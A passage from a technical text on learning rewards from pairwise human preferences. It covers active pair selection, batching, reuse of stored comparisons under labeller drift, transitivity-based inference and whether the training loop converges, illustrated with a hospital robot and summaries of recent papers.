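More recent evidence is less favourable to active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on language models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained directly on comparisons of their latest responses. Compared with random pairs, active selection barely raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The paper suggests that fresh responses from a capable model are already varied enough for random pairs to work well.

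The method first selects the prompts with the most varied responses, and then the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. The second step favours pairs whose labels are easy to predict, whereas selecting by information gain does nearly the opposite. So the experiment is strong evidence against this method but weaker evidence against active selection in general. The method did help preserve accuracy on general benchmarks when the smaller model, Gemma-2B, learned to avoid harmful answers. Under one judge, random selection cut that accuracy by about 10 points on average, with huge variation between runs, while active selection left it unchanged.

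### Pairs that matter to the policy

Learning w as precisely as possible can be a waste of labels. If the hospital has only routes A and B, the robot's choice depends on w·u with u = (1, −1). The variance of this quantity is u′H⁻¹u = 0.303, and a new comparison z reduces it by about

p(1 − p)(u′H⁻¹z)² / (1 + p(1 − p)z′H⁻¹z).

The comparison at (2, 2), which was the most useful for estimating w, reduces this variance by less than 0.1 percent. Another comparison at (1, −1) reduces it by 6 percent. Designers with more than two routes can repeat this calculation for every pair of routes that could still be best.

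*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a fixed dataset. In its theoretical method, the learner keeps only the policies that are best under some plausible reward. From these it picks the two whose difference in value varies most across the plausible rewards, with one reward strongly favouring the first policy and another strongly favouring the second. The labeller then compares a trajectory from each.

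The practical version trains several reward models on the answers so far, and a value function V for each. It then picks the two stored trajectories that maximise

|(Vᵢ(first) − Vⱼ(first)) − (Vᵢ(second) − Vⱼ(second))|,

where i and j are two of the models. If V were simply the total reward w·Phi, this would equal |(wᵢ − wⱼ)·z|. The practical version searches the whole dataset instead of only the trajectories of policies that might be best, and it doesn't discount predictable answers. Suppose the plausible weights are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and a third rollout, C, gets nowhere and stays right next to people, so that its Phi is (0, 0). With V equal to total reward, A against C scores 3 and A against B scores 2, although every labeller would reject C.

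The method still did well with only ten comparisons per task. An experiment on seven simulated robot-arm tasks changed only the way of choosing pairs:

| Task | Random | Reward disagreement | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a bin | 72 | 79 | 93 |
| Pressing a button | 77 | 67 | 78 |
| Closing a door | 72 | 88 | 95 |
| Closing a tap | 59 | 49 | 73 |
| Inserting a peg | 14 | 10 | 79 |
| Reaching | 83 | 87 | 88 |
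| Sweeping | 29 | 18 | 79 |
| Average | 58 | 57 | 83 |

Choosing pairs by disagreement about the reward did no better than choosing them at random, which suggests that what the uncertainty is about matters a great deal when there are very few labels. OPRIDE had the highest score on all seven tasks, though most of the average gain comes from the peg and sweeping tasks.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead want the fitted reward to order every pair in the pool correctly. A pair with a very uncertain reward gap needs no more labels if all the plausible gaps are above zero. They divide the standard error of the gap, √(z′H⁻¹z), by the size of the true gap, |w·z|, and allocate labels to minimize the largest ratio. Using the fitted weights in place of the true ones, the ratio is 0.75 for both (1, 1) and (2, 2), because scaling a pair multiplies its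 standard error and its gap by the same factor. The ratio is 1.9 for (0, 1), because the designers aren't sure that the labeller values clearance at all.

A rule that selects near-ties for labeling suits a reward model that has to rank many responses. It is less suitable for training a single policy, because choosing the wrong side of a near-tie lowers the policy's performance very little.

### Are the selected pairs too hard to judge?

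People might give worse answers to selected pairs than to random ones. Bıyık and colleagues' 2020 paper describes a car that needs to learn how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. A question that halves this range could compare 24.9 with 25.1, which nobody can tell apart. Choosing pairs by information gain avoids such questions, but it can still produce hard choices, such as the pair at (−0.6, 2), where two obvious changes nearly cancel out. The sigmoid treats the answer as a coin toss, but a tired labeller might follow a simple habit, such as always choosing the safer run.

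The designers can let the labeller answer "about equal". The 2019 experiments modelled this answer with Rao and Kupper's formula for ties, and allowing it reduced the number of wrong answers from simulated labellers. The designers can also give a larger penalty to pairs that differ in several features at once. One of the penalties in the same paper shrinks as the gap between the largest and second-largest feature differences grows.

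In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot first learns from demonstrations and identifies the features that the teacher didn't demonstrate well. It discards what it inferred about those features' weights, so that selecting questions by information gain favors those features, and asks the person to focus on them when comparing. In simulation, discarding the inferences improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8 percent when there were few questions. In a user study, discarding the inferences and telling people which features to focus on each improved the learned reward, and doing both worked better than either alone.

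The explanations also change the fit, because the robot drops progress from w·z for any answer where it asked the labeller to focus on clearance. If the labeller still considers progress, the fitted weight on clearance will include the effect of progress. The simulated labellers followed the instruction perfectly, so the user study is the better evidence that real people follow it closely enough.

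### Selection when the model is wrong

Selecting pairs does not bias the likelihood if the linear preference model is right, because the selection rule uses only features and past answers. If the model is wrong, the fitted weights depend on the mix of pairs labeled, and an active rule can choose a very unusual mix.

This can go badly wrong in the earlier speed example, where the labeller likes speed 1 best. Suppose the fitted weight on speed is near zero. The model then gives every answer a probability near one half, so the score p(1 − p)z′H⁻¹z is highest for the largest contrast, speed 2 against speed 0. The labeller is indifferent between them and picks each half the time, which keeps the weight near zero, so the rule selects the same pair again. The designers become more certain that speed doesn't matter, and they never see the comparisons with speed 1 that would reveal the mistake.

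Random pairs would reveal the problem because they would include speed 1, though they would not fix the reward. Data chosen using the model is poor evidence about the model, so designers who use active selection should reserve some labels, perhaps one in five, for random pairs and use those to check the model.

### Choosing a batch

Updating the weights after every answer keeps the labeller waiting and prevents several labellers from working at once. Labelling pairs in batches of ten avoids this, but the ten pairs with the highest scores are often near-copies of each other. If the robot's pool contains many pairs like (2, 2) and many like (−0.6, 2), the ten best are all of the first kind. Labelling those ten would shrink the area of the ellipse by 46 percent, while labelling five of each kind would shrink it by 51 percent.

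With a linear reward, the labeller's answers do not appear in H, so the designers can find the better batch by choosing one pair, adding its p(1 − p)zz′ to H as though it had already been labelled, and scoring the remaining pairs again. After they add one pair at (2, 2), the score of a second pair there falls from 0.24 to 0.20, slightly below the score of (−0.6, 2). Chen and colleagues suggest the same kind of step-by-step selection for their eigenvalue rule. The batch version of Das and colleagues' method updates its matrix only at the end of each batch, so it can pick nearly identical pairs.

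Bıyık and Sadigh instead start with the 200 highest-scoring pairs and look for ten that are far apart. They consider three ways of doing this:

- Sort the 200 feature differences into ten clusters and take the most central member of each.
- Do the same using only the feature differences on the outer boundary of the set.
- Repeatedly find the two closest feature differences and discard the one with the lower score, until ten remain.

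The last method, successive elimination, always keeps the highest-scoring pair. Batches of size b therefore need at most b times as many questions as the guarantee for choosing one pair at a time, up to the same approximations. The proof assumes that the other b − 1 pairs contribute nothing, so it does not account for any benefit from variety, which is the reason for using the method. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) also combines uncertainty with diversity when selecting batches of trajectory pairs, to learn the objective of a controller that plans ahead.

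Batches should be small at first because each p is computed from the current weights, and after only a dozen answers, the next few can still change those weights a lot.

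## Reusing comparisons across training iterations

Each training iteration adds a batch of comparisons to the store, and after ten iterations most of the stored rollouts come from policies that the designers have long since replaced. They can reuse this material in four ways:

- fit w to the old comparisons as well as the new ones
- put old rollouts into new pairs for the labeller to judge
- run the optimiser over the same comparisons several times
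- train the policy on old experience, with rewards recalculated from the latest weights.

Repeated passes and recalculated rewards need no new answers, but they add no information about w. Old comparisons add information if they are still evidence about the weights the designers want to know.

### The case for keeping every comparison

The argument for fitting w to the whole store has four premises:

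1. The labeller's weights stay the same.
2. The features stay the same.
3. The linear preference model is right.
4. Apart from chance, the labeller's answer depends only on the two trajectories in the pair.

If all four hold, every answer in the store follows sigmoid(w·z) with the same w, whichever policies produced the rollouts, and leaving any answer out of the fit wastes information. (As with active selection, the influence of earlier answers on later pairs doesn't invalidate the likelihood, although it complicates the confidence bounds.)

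The gain is large at first. If the hospital robot's designers collect 30 comparisons per iteration with the same mix of pairs, the standard error of the progress weight falls from 0.56 after one iteration to 0.28 after four. To do as well with only the latest batch, they would need 120 comparisons in every iteration.

The features can change unintentionally, for example if the software divides each one by its standard deviation in the current batch. Clearance had a standard deviation of 50 centimetres across the early rollouts and 10 centimetres later, so a one-metre difference would count as 2 in an early z and 10 in a late one. A single fixed scale avoids this. If the designers add a feature, such as noise, they also have to calculate it for the old rollouts, so they need to have kept the recordings and not just the values of z. If a neural network computes Phi and keeps training, they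 have to run the new network on every old trajectory before refitting.

If the linear model is wrong, the fitted weights depend on the mix of pairs in the data. That mix changes slowly as comparisons accumulate. By the tenth iteration, the latest batch makes up only a tenth of the stored comparisons.

The labeller's answers can also depend on more than the pair being compared. In the delivery-game experiments of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, changing only the wording of the question slightly changed people's answers, so designers who rewrite their instructions between iterations may be pooling answers to different questions. Recording the date, labeller and wording with each answer lets designers fit a separate consistency factor for each batch, which corrects for changes in how noisy the answers are but not for changes in the trade-offs labellers make.

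### A labeller whose standards drift

Suppose the ward gets busier and the labeller's progress weight rises by 0.1 each iteration. For a pair with z = (1, 0), this changes the chance of picking the faster run by only about two percentage points each time, but old answers pull the estimate towards the labeller's earlier standards.

If the designers fit only the latest m batches, the average answer is (m − 1)/2 iterations old. The expected squared error of the progress weight is then about

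0.319/m + (0.1 × (m − 1)/2)²,

where 0.319 is the variance from a single batch and the squared term is the bias due to drift.

| Batches in the window | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

A window of four batches is best, and five is almost as good. Keeping all 20 is nearly three times as bad as using only the latest. If the weight drifted by 0.01 per iteration, the best window would be about 19 batches. If it instead moved up or down at random by 0.1 each iteration, the best window would be about ten, because some of the changes would cancel out.

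The designers can also gradually reduce the weight of old comparisons. If each comparison's weight is multiplied by 0.6 at every iteration, the squared error eventually matches that of the four-batch window.

The rate of drift isn't known in advance. The cleanest test for drift is to show the labeller some old pairs again, since a change in the answers to identical pairs can't come from a change in the robot. But detecting a rise in the progress weight from 1.0 to 1.4 at two standard errors would take about 280 answers to pairs with z = (1, 0) at the start and another 280 at the end. With 30 comparisons per iteration, it is more practical to fit the model to several windows of comparisons and see, over many iterations, which window best predicts the next batch before that batch is added to the store.

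Using only a window of recent comparisons also assumes that the labeller's latest standards are the right ones. That is reasonable if the ward's needs have changed or the labeller has learned to spot near-collisions. If the labeller has become tired or lenient, the early answers may be the better guide. The designers can't determine from the statistics which has happened.

### Four iterations with a language model

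Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested several kinds of reuse on a small language model, a policy with 410 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters simulated the labeller. In each of four iterations, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the labeller compared them. The researchers then trained a reward model on the comparisons, always starting from the same base model of 70 million parameters, and trained the policy on that model's reward for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly all settings with eight random seeds.

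They compared three ways of using the stored comparisons:

- keep all of them, which meant 4,000 by the last iteration
- keep only the latest 1,000
- draw a sample from every iteration, with the total held constant.

Each policy was scored by the simulated labeller's reward at a given KL divergence from the starting policy. After one iteration, policies that moved more than about 200 nats (the unit of KL divergence) from the start collapsed to negative scores, because training had exploited errors in the fitted reward. After four iterations, scores stayed positive even at that distance under all three approaches. Keeping all comparisons did best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, and sampling from them did slightly better than using only the latest batch. This ranking had appeared by the second iteration. Including each prompt exactly once in the sample helped only a little.

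The advantage of keeping everything can't be attributed to the age of the comparisons alone, because that reward model also had four times as much data by the end. Comparing sampling with the latest batch is a better test of the effect of age, since both used the same amount of data. The mixture of old and new comparisons was no worse than new ones alone. But the simulated labeller had a fixed reward, so its standards could not drift.

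Wolf and colleagues also tried carrying over the old reward models instead of the old comparisons. They averaged the models' scores, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' parameters. With the 70-million-parameter models, none of these did much better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved substantially and by the fourth iteration approached the results of keeping all the data.

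The policy can also be carried over between iterations, but this did harm. Restarting from the original policy each time was the most robust choice. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy never recovered from its early exploitation of the reward, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth iterations. Restarting from a point between the old and new policies gave steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover. Across methods, most of the gains came in the first three iterations, and some exploitation of the reward remained after the fourth.

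These reward models are neural networks, so the results apply to linear fits only by analogy. For a linear reward, averaging the scores of several fits is the same as averaging their weights, and can be much worse than refitting to the pooled comparisons. In the earlier example, 100 comparisons gave the progress weight a standard error of 0.24 with varied rollouts and 0.73 with a settled policy. Averaging the two fits equally gives a standard error of 0.38, which is worse than the first fit alone, while fitting all 200 comparisons together gives 0.23. Weighting each fit by its information matrix is therefore a better way to combine them.

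The finding about restarts may carry over better. Refitting a linear reward corrects its weights, but a robot that has learned to always take the busy corridor may no longer try the quiet one.

### New pairs from old rollouts

Reusing an old rollout takes no robot time, and each one can appear in many new pairs. If the designers have 60 stored rollouts and record 20 more, the new ones form 190 pairs among themselves and 1,200 with the old ones. The labeller judges these pairs by current standards, so using old recordings doesn't introduce outdated judgements.

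The feature differences among N rollouts span at most N − 1 directions. With 100 rollouts, the labeller can judge all 4,950 pairs, but their differences span at most 99 directions, too few to determine 4,096 weights. This limit doesn't matter for the robot, which has only two features.

Reusing a rollout doesn't make the answers dependent if the linear preference model is right, because the model treats each answer as a separate random draw. But a rollout may have a peculiarity that the features miss, such as a squeaking wheel, which affects every pair that includes that rollout. The designers can limit how often each rollout appears, and calculate standard errors that allow for correlation between pairs that share a rollout. If they repeat a pair, they should wait long enough for the labeller to forget the first answer. A labeller who remembers it will probably repeat it, which adds little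 information.

### Pairs inferred by transitivity

If preferences are transitive, a labeller who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, so that third comparison can be stored without asking. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2023) introduces SeqRank, a method based on this idea. The labeller compares each new rollout with the previous one in the sequential version, or with the best so far in the root version. Both versions need only N + 1 rollouts for N answers, compared with 2N for separate pairs.

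In the root version, if rollouts arrive in random order, the nth rollout is the best so far with probability 1/n. The method then records n − 1 wins, one over each earlier rollout; otherwise it records one loss. The expected number of new pairs is therefore 2(n − 1)/n, which approaches 2 per answer as n grows. Thirty answers give about 54 pairs on average. For the sequential version, Hwang and colleagues calculate 1.39 pairs per answer, although adding up the probability that each stretch of the chain is in order gives 1.44.

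The method assumes a labeller who never makes mistakes, in which case the inferred pairs add nothing to a linear fit. Suppose the labeller prefers trajectory A to B and B to C, and the method infers a preference for A over C. The feature difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, so any weights that correctly predict the labeller's two answers also predict the inferred one.

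Suppose the labeller follows the linear preference model, and A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The labeller prefers A to B and B to C about 53 percent of the time, and reverses both preferences about 7 percent of the time. When the two answers allow an inference, the inferred answer therefore favours A over C with probability exactly sigmoid(2), or about 88 percent. The same holds for longer chains, because the odds multiply. The sequential version's inferred answers therefore have the right probabilities and don't bias the weights. The root version can bias them, because it infers only wins for a new rollout.

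Even without bias, the inferred pairs make the fit worse. They repeat information from the real answers, so runs of consistent answers count too heavily. In a long chain of rollouts with equal rewards and independently drawn features, including the inferred pairs raises the variance of the weights by 50 percent. Computing standard errors as if all the pairs were independent would give only a third of that variance. The number of pairs is also a poor measure of information. In the sequential version, a labeller who answers at random produces 2 pairs per answer, which is more than a labeller who never errs produces.

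Hwang and colleagues account for the dependence by including the factor √((D + 1)/S) in their error bound, where S is the number of pairs and D is the largest number of other pairs that any one pair depends on. For 30 answers in the root version, D can be almost 60, so the 54 pairs count as roughly one independent pair. The bound still shrinks as iterations accumulate, at the same rate as for separate pairs, but it gives no reason to expect the inferred pairs to help.

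The experiments were nevertheless encouraging. These are some of the averages over ten runs with a simulated labeller, where walking tasks have a reward score and the others a success rate:

| Task | Separate pairs | Sequential | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 863 | 884 | 908 |
| Four-legged walking | 354 | 480 | 729 |
| Opening a door | 78% | 77% | 98% |
| Sweeping | 68% | 56% | 88% |
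| Hammering | 31% | 31% | 49% |

Across all tasks, the root version improved scores by 29 percent in locomotion and success rates by 25 percent in manipulation, while the sequential version improved them by 10 percent and 1 percent. On a real robot arm that placed blocks, the success rate after 800 answers was 34 percent with separate pairs, 41 percent with the sequential version and 51 percent with the root version.

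These comparisons changed the choice of pairs and added the inferred answers at the same time. The root version always includes the best rollout so far, which may be the one that matters most to the policy. The rewards also used a neural network to compute the features, and extra pairs can change how such a network trains even when they contain no new information. Fitting the same rewards to the real answers alone would separate these explanations. For a linear reward, keeping only the real answers is the sensible choice.

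In a study with 35 participants, people were also more satisfied with the root version, giving it an average score of 3.93 out of 5, compared with 2.20 for separate pairs. They said it was convenient to compare new behaviour with their current favourite. But repeated comparisons with a favourite could weaken the assumption that an answer depends only on the pair, because someone who has picked the same rollout five times may pick it again out of habit.

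### Repeated passes and the cost of refitting

An optimiser usually has to go through the same comparisons many times to minimise L, but the repeated passes add no evidence. If the estimate is finite and unique, 200 passes and 2,000 passes end at practically the same weights, and starting from the previous iteration's weights only saves time. The number of passes affects the result when the answers are separated, or when a neural network can memorise them.

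If the designers accidentally enter all 30 of the robot's comparisons twice, however, the reported variances halve, although the unpenalised weights stay at (0.99, 0.28). A ridge penalty with λ = 1 also loses half its strength relative to the data, so the penalised weights move from (0.74, 0.14) to (0.85, 0.19).

Refitting gets slower as the store grows, but this hardly matters for the hospital robot. With 30 new comparisons and one refit per iteration, a hundred iterations require about 150,000 comparison evaluations for each pass of the optimiser, which take a computer a fraction of a second with two features. The slowdown is a more serious concern for a system that learns from millions of users and updates after every answer. Each refit to t comparisons there takes time proportional to about t log t, and the system has to store them all.

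### Updating the weights in one pass

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, the current title of *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, replace refitting with a one-pass update. The algorithm stores only the weights w and a matrix H, which start at zero and at λ times the identity matrix. For each new comparison, it takes these steps:

1. Calculate p = sigmoid(w·z) and the gradient g = (p − y)z.
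2. Form a temporary matrix M = H + ηp(1 − p)zz′, where η is the step size.
3. Change the weights to w − ηM⁻¹g.
4. If the new weights are longer than the norm bound B, replace them with the closest vector inside the bound, using M to measure distance.
5. Recalculate p at the new weights, add p(1 − p)zz′ to H, and discard the comparison.

Each update resembles a Newton step that uses H to represent the curvature from all earlier comparisons. The time per update doesn't grow with the number of past comparisons.

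H records how much the past comparisons revealed about each direction of w. The weights reflect the answers, but the answers themselves aren't stored. This is enough to update w, but without a full store of comparisons, designers can't remove one unreliable labeller's answers, test a different window or check the model on old pairs. They also can't add a feature, because H doesn't record how that feature varied in past comparisons. Li and colleagues assume fixed features and leave changing ones to future work. Designers could handle drift by shrinking H a little before each iteration, which lets new answers move the weights further, but the guarantee doesn't cover this change.

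The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error satisfies

√((ŵ − w)′H(ŵ − w)) ≤ C√d (ln(t/δ))²

after every comparison t, where ŵ is the one-pass estimate, d is the number of features and C doesn't depend on t or d. Because the bound holds at all times together, the designers can stop whenever they like. As noted earlier, it doesn't contain kappa, but the logarithm is not small. With 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the squared logarithm is about 149.

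A small example shows how conservative the theory is. Suppose there is one feature, every pair has z = 1, and the labeller picks the first rollout 8 times out of 10. Refitting with a ridge penalty of λ = 1 gives w = 0.90. One pass with λ = 1 and η = 1 gives 0.88 if the eight wins come first and 0.89 if the two losses do, so the order hardly matters and the approximation is good. The proof of the guarantee uses much larger values. With B = 2 and the norm of Phi at most 1, η is about 3.3 and λ is about 1,200, and w is only 0.008 after the same ten answers.

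Li and colleagues tested a practical version on features from the last layers of two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Storing and inverting H takes a lot of computation at this size, so they used the curvature of the current loss and a damping term that grows during training. The tests therefore only approximate the matrix in the theory. With 6,400 comparisons, the results were:

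| Model and choice of pairs | Accuracy, maximum likelihood | Accuracy, one pass | Seconds, maximum likelihood | Seconds, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, active | 69.82% | 70.43% | 4,982 | 1,489 |
| Llama, random | 69.51% | 68.97% | 4,876 | 1,456 |
| Qwen, active | 67.25% | 67.11% | 4,701 | 1,325 |
| Qwen, random | 67.36% | 66.80% | 4,653 | 1,312 |

The one-pass update was more than three times as fast as maximum likelihood, but it was more accurate in only one of the four rows, Llama with active selection. Its lead there, 0.6 points, was larger than the reported variation of 0.3 to 0.4. In the other three rows, maximum likelihood led by 0.1 to 0.6 points, with a reported variation of 0.4 to 0.6. In a separate test with 30,000 randomly chosen comparisons, the one-pass update reached a lower loss and a higher accuracy sooner than maximum likelihood.

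If the maximum likelihood fit changes only the 4,096 weights of the top layer, 6,400 comparisons give it fewer than two per weight. The comparisons are then almost certainly linearly separable, so the accuracy depends on when the optimiser stops. The times also seem long for a linear fit. With the features already computed, a modern computer can fit 4,096 weights to 6,400 comparisons in seconds or minutes, so running the language model probably took much of the measured time. Designers who save the feature vectors can refit without repeating most of that computation.

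Discarding comparisons doesn't always save memory either. With d features, storing n feature differences takes nd numbers, and storing H takes d². With 4,096 features, the comparisons take less space than H until there are 4,096 of them. The one-pass update makes most sense for a system that receives a continuous stream of answers or runs on a device that can't store them. For the hospital robot, refitting takes little computation and keeps the old answers available for checking.

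### Filtering the stored comparisons

Shi and colleagues store all past comparisons but fit to a sample of them. Their method measures a comparison's importance as the largest share it could contribute to the total squared disagreement between any two plausible rewards. The more important a comparison is, the more likely the method is to include it in the sample. A comparison included with probability r gets weight 1/r in the fit, so on average the objective is the same as it would be with all the comparisons.

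As a rough linear example, suppose the robot has stored 300 comparisons with z = (1, 0) from empty corridors and three with z = (0, 1) from busy ones. The importance is about 1/300 for each empty-corridor comparison and 1/3 for each busy-corridor one. If the method keeps each comparison with probability 30 times its importance, up to a maximum of 1, it keeps about 30 of the 300 and counts each ten times. It always keeps the three from busy corridors, which provide the information about the clearance weight. Keeping only the latest 30 comparisons could lose all three.

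The algorithm filters samples this way because the proof of its regret bound requires that its measure of uncertainty not be too sensitive to a few of them. Filtering doesn't make the weights more accurate. In the example, it raises the standard error of the progress weight to about what 30 comparisons would give, so designers with enough memory have no statistical reason to filter.

The fit, not the filter, handles bad labels. It uses a separate set of weights to reduce the influence of comparisons where the current estimate is very uncertain. A misleading label does the most damage there because few others contradict it. The fit minimises weighted squared errors in the predicted probabilities, not the negative log-likelihood.

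Shi and colleagues mention drifting calibration as one source of imperfect labels, but steady drift eventually exceeds their fixed limit on total deviation. If the ward's priorities have really changed, their fixed ideal labeller is also the wrong target, and using only recent comparisons or gradually reducing the weight of older ones suits the problem better.

### Giving old experience new rewards

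A replay buffer stores the reward for each step along with the state and action, so the stored rewards become outdated when the designers refit w. PEBBLE, the method that explores before asking for labels, therefore recalculates the stored rewards with the latest reward model. Training on this older experience requires an off-policy method, which can learn from actions that an earlier policy chose.

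Suppose the robot's first fit is (3, 0.5) and a later fit is (1, 2). The buffer contains a hurried step with features (0.05, 0.01) and a cautious step with features (0.04, 0.02):

| Step | Reward under the first fit | Reward under the later fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 0.155 | 0.07 |
| Cautious | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The later weights favour the cautious step. But if the robot recorded the hurried step under the first fit and the cautious one under the later fit, the buffer holds rewards of 0.155 and 0.08, and hurrying looks almost twice as good. Relabelling both steps with the later weights removes the inconsistency. With a linear reward, relabelling takes one multiplication and addition per feature for each stored step, provided the designers saved phi.

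Relabelling lets the policy learn from experience whose original rewards were wrong, but the new rewards are only as accurate as w. If the clearance weight is still wrong, relabelling applies that error across the whole buffer.

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, assign rewards to old experience before the labeller makes any comparisons. They take 50,000 steps from a random policy and give every step the lowest possible reward, assuming that random behaviour is nearly worthless. They train the reward model to predict these rewards, put the same steps into the replay buffer, and train the agent briefly before the first comparison, so that the labeller sees something other than random behaviour.

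They added this procedure to four preference-based methods, including PEBBLE, on nine simulated tasks. It significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and made neither significantly worse in the others. It also improved on PEBBLE in two tasks where 16 people gave the answers. In a walking task where a simulated labeller gave numerical scores, using only the reward training or only the buffer did worse than using both.

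The reward training would do little for a linear reward, because it changes where the fit starts, and a convex fit with a unique finite minimum ends in the same place wherever it starts. Keeping the invented rewards in the fit as permanent data would change the result, possibly for the worse. If the random robot wandered through empty corridors, its clearance was high while its invented reward was as low as possible, so the fit would assign clearance no value. The designers can still put the random steps into the buffer and relabel them once the labeller's answers give a first estimate of w.

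## Whether the whole training loop converges

Each fit changes how the robot behaves, which changes the evidence for the next fit. If the fitted clearance weight is too low, the robot drives closer to people and the labeller judges different pairs. Those pairs may correct the weight, but the robot may also stop producing the rollouts that would correct it.

### How the loop stalls

The labeller again has true weights (1, 2). Route A, the busy corridor, has an average Phi of (4, 1) and a reward of 6. Route B, the quiet corridor, has an average Phi of (3, 2) and a reward of 7. Progress varies slightly from run to run, but clearance is constant within each corridor.

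The designers begin with three comparisons of a busy run and a quiet run, each with z = (1, −1). The labeller prefers the busy run 27 percent of the time, so the busy run has an 18 percent chance of winning at least two of the three. If it wins exactly two, the fitted value of w·z is ln 2, or 0.69, in favour of the busy corridor. A robot trained greedily on this reward takes the busy corridor every time.

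From then on, every pair contains two busy runs, and the second entry of z is zero. These comparisons make the estimate of the progress weight increasingly precise. As it approaches 1, the estimated clearance weight approaches 0.31, because the difference between the two weights is estimated only from the three early answers, which give 0.69. After a million comparisons, the robot still loses 1 unit of reward per run. Held-out comparisons from recent rollouts would not reveal the error, because they don't involve clearance either.

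More mixed pairs at the beginning would make a wrong start less likely. But the risk stays above zero for any fixed number of pairs, so the expected total loss grows in proportion to the number of runs.

An agent that receives numerical rewards has some protection against overrating a route, because it takes the route and receives less reward than it predicted. Comparisons reveal only differences between runs, so if both runs use a busy corridor, comparing them can't show that the corridor is worse than a quiet one.

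MORAL, a 2022 method by Peschl and colleagues, learns weights over separate reward components. It keeps a distribution over the weights and trains the policy on their average. As training produces trajectories, MORAL scores pairs of them by volume removal and sends the labeller the highest-scoring pair since the last question. Peschl and colleagues note that drawing questions from the current policy's experience can lead to solutions that are only locally optimal. They therefore reward the policy for acting somewhat randomly, and suggest a separate exploration policy for tasks where rewards are rare.

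Their simulated delivery task shows signs of the problem. With active selection, asking more questions brought the agent's behaviour closer to the labeller's priorities. With randomly chosen pairs, 50 questions gave a worse match than 25, which they attribute to the narrow range of trajectories from the current policy. They also trained Christiano and colleagues' method there, and under two of the three sets of priorities it did not learn to avoid breaking vases. They suspect that trajectories with few broken vases rarely came up for comparison. Both explanations are plausible but untested, because neither experiment changed the source of the trajectories.

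### Confidence bounds for dependent comparisons

The pairs in a training loop depend on earlier answers, so the stored comparisons are not independent samples. Suppose the labeller prefers an extra metre of clearance 73 percent of the time, and the designers ask about one such pair. If the labeller picks the run with more clearance, the robot keeps varying its clearance and the labeller answers nine more comparisons. Otherwise, the robot stops varying it and no more answers are collected. Over many repetitions of this project, the average share of answers favouring clearance would be 55 percent instead of 73, because projects whose first answer goes against clearance never collect the later answers that would correct it.

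If each answer favours clearance with probability 0.73, consider a running total that gains 0.27 for each answer in favour and loses 0.73 for each answer against. Whatever the earlier answers were, the next one changes the total by zero on average, which makes the total a martingale. At the true weights, the gradient of the negative log-likelihood, the sum of (p − y)z, is also a martingale, provided that each pair is chosen before its answer arrives. The proof of the fixed-data error bound needs this gradient to be small, and martingale inequalities show that it is without requiring independent comparisons.

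Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, use a bound of this kind from earlier work on logistic bandits by Faury and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, after every comparison t,

√((w − ŵ)′V(w − ŵ)) ≤ 2κb, where b = B√λ + √(ln(1/δ) + 2d ln(1 + tL/(κλd))).

Here w is the true weight vector and ŵ is its ridge estimate with penalty λ, moved inside the norm bound B if necessary. V is the sum of zz′ over the comparisons so far, plus κλ times the identity matrix. As before, d is the number of features, κ is the nonlinearity constant and L is the greatest length of Phi. The weights that satisfy the inequality form the confidence set.

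The bound holds for any rule that chooses pairs from past data, and the designers can stop whenever they like. To allow this, it multiplies d by a logarithm, which the fixed-data bound does not. With two features, δ = 0.05, L = 1 and κλ = 1, the second square root in b is 6.1 after 10,000 comparisons. Without that factor, it would be 2.2.

The training loop can stall even when the confidence set is valid. In the corridor example, the set can contain the true weights, but it stays wide along (1, −1) no matter how many busy runs the labeller compares. The loop stalls because the greedy policy depends only on ŵ and not on the rest of the set.

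### The Dueling RL algorithm

Pacchiano and colleagues use the whole set to decide what to try next. When the designers know how the world responds to each action, they can calculate the average Phi of any policy. Write v for the difference between two policies' average Phi. Each round has seven steps:

1. Fit w to all the stored comparisons.
2. Form the confidence set around the fit.
3. Keep each policy that could still be the best. A policy stays if, against every other policy, its fitted advantage ŵ·v plus an allowance for uncertainty is at least zero. The allowance is g√(v′V⁻¹v), where g is the radius of the confidence set, 2κb, plus an extra term that can be larger than the radius itself.
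4. Among the remaining policies, find the two with the largest √(v′V⁻¹v). These are the two whose difference in value is most uncertain.
5. Roll out each of them once.
6. Ask the labeller which trajectory is better.
7. Add the comparison to the store.

In steps 3 and 4, V contains the average differences v between the policies already compared, because the algorithm chooses between policies, not individual trajectories. The extra term in g accounts for the mismatch between these averages and the trajectories the labeller judged.

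This example uses the 30 comparisons that gave weights of (0.99, 0.28) and an allowance of two standard errors. The robot can follow route A, route B or a useless policy C with Phi = (0, 0). The fitted advantage of A over C is 4.3 with a standard error of 2.6. The advantage is less than two standard errors, so C could still be best. The difference between A and C is also the most uncertain, so the algorithm compares them, even though A's fitted chance of winning is 99 percent. Like some of the selection rules described earlier, step 4 ignores how predictable the answer is.

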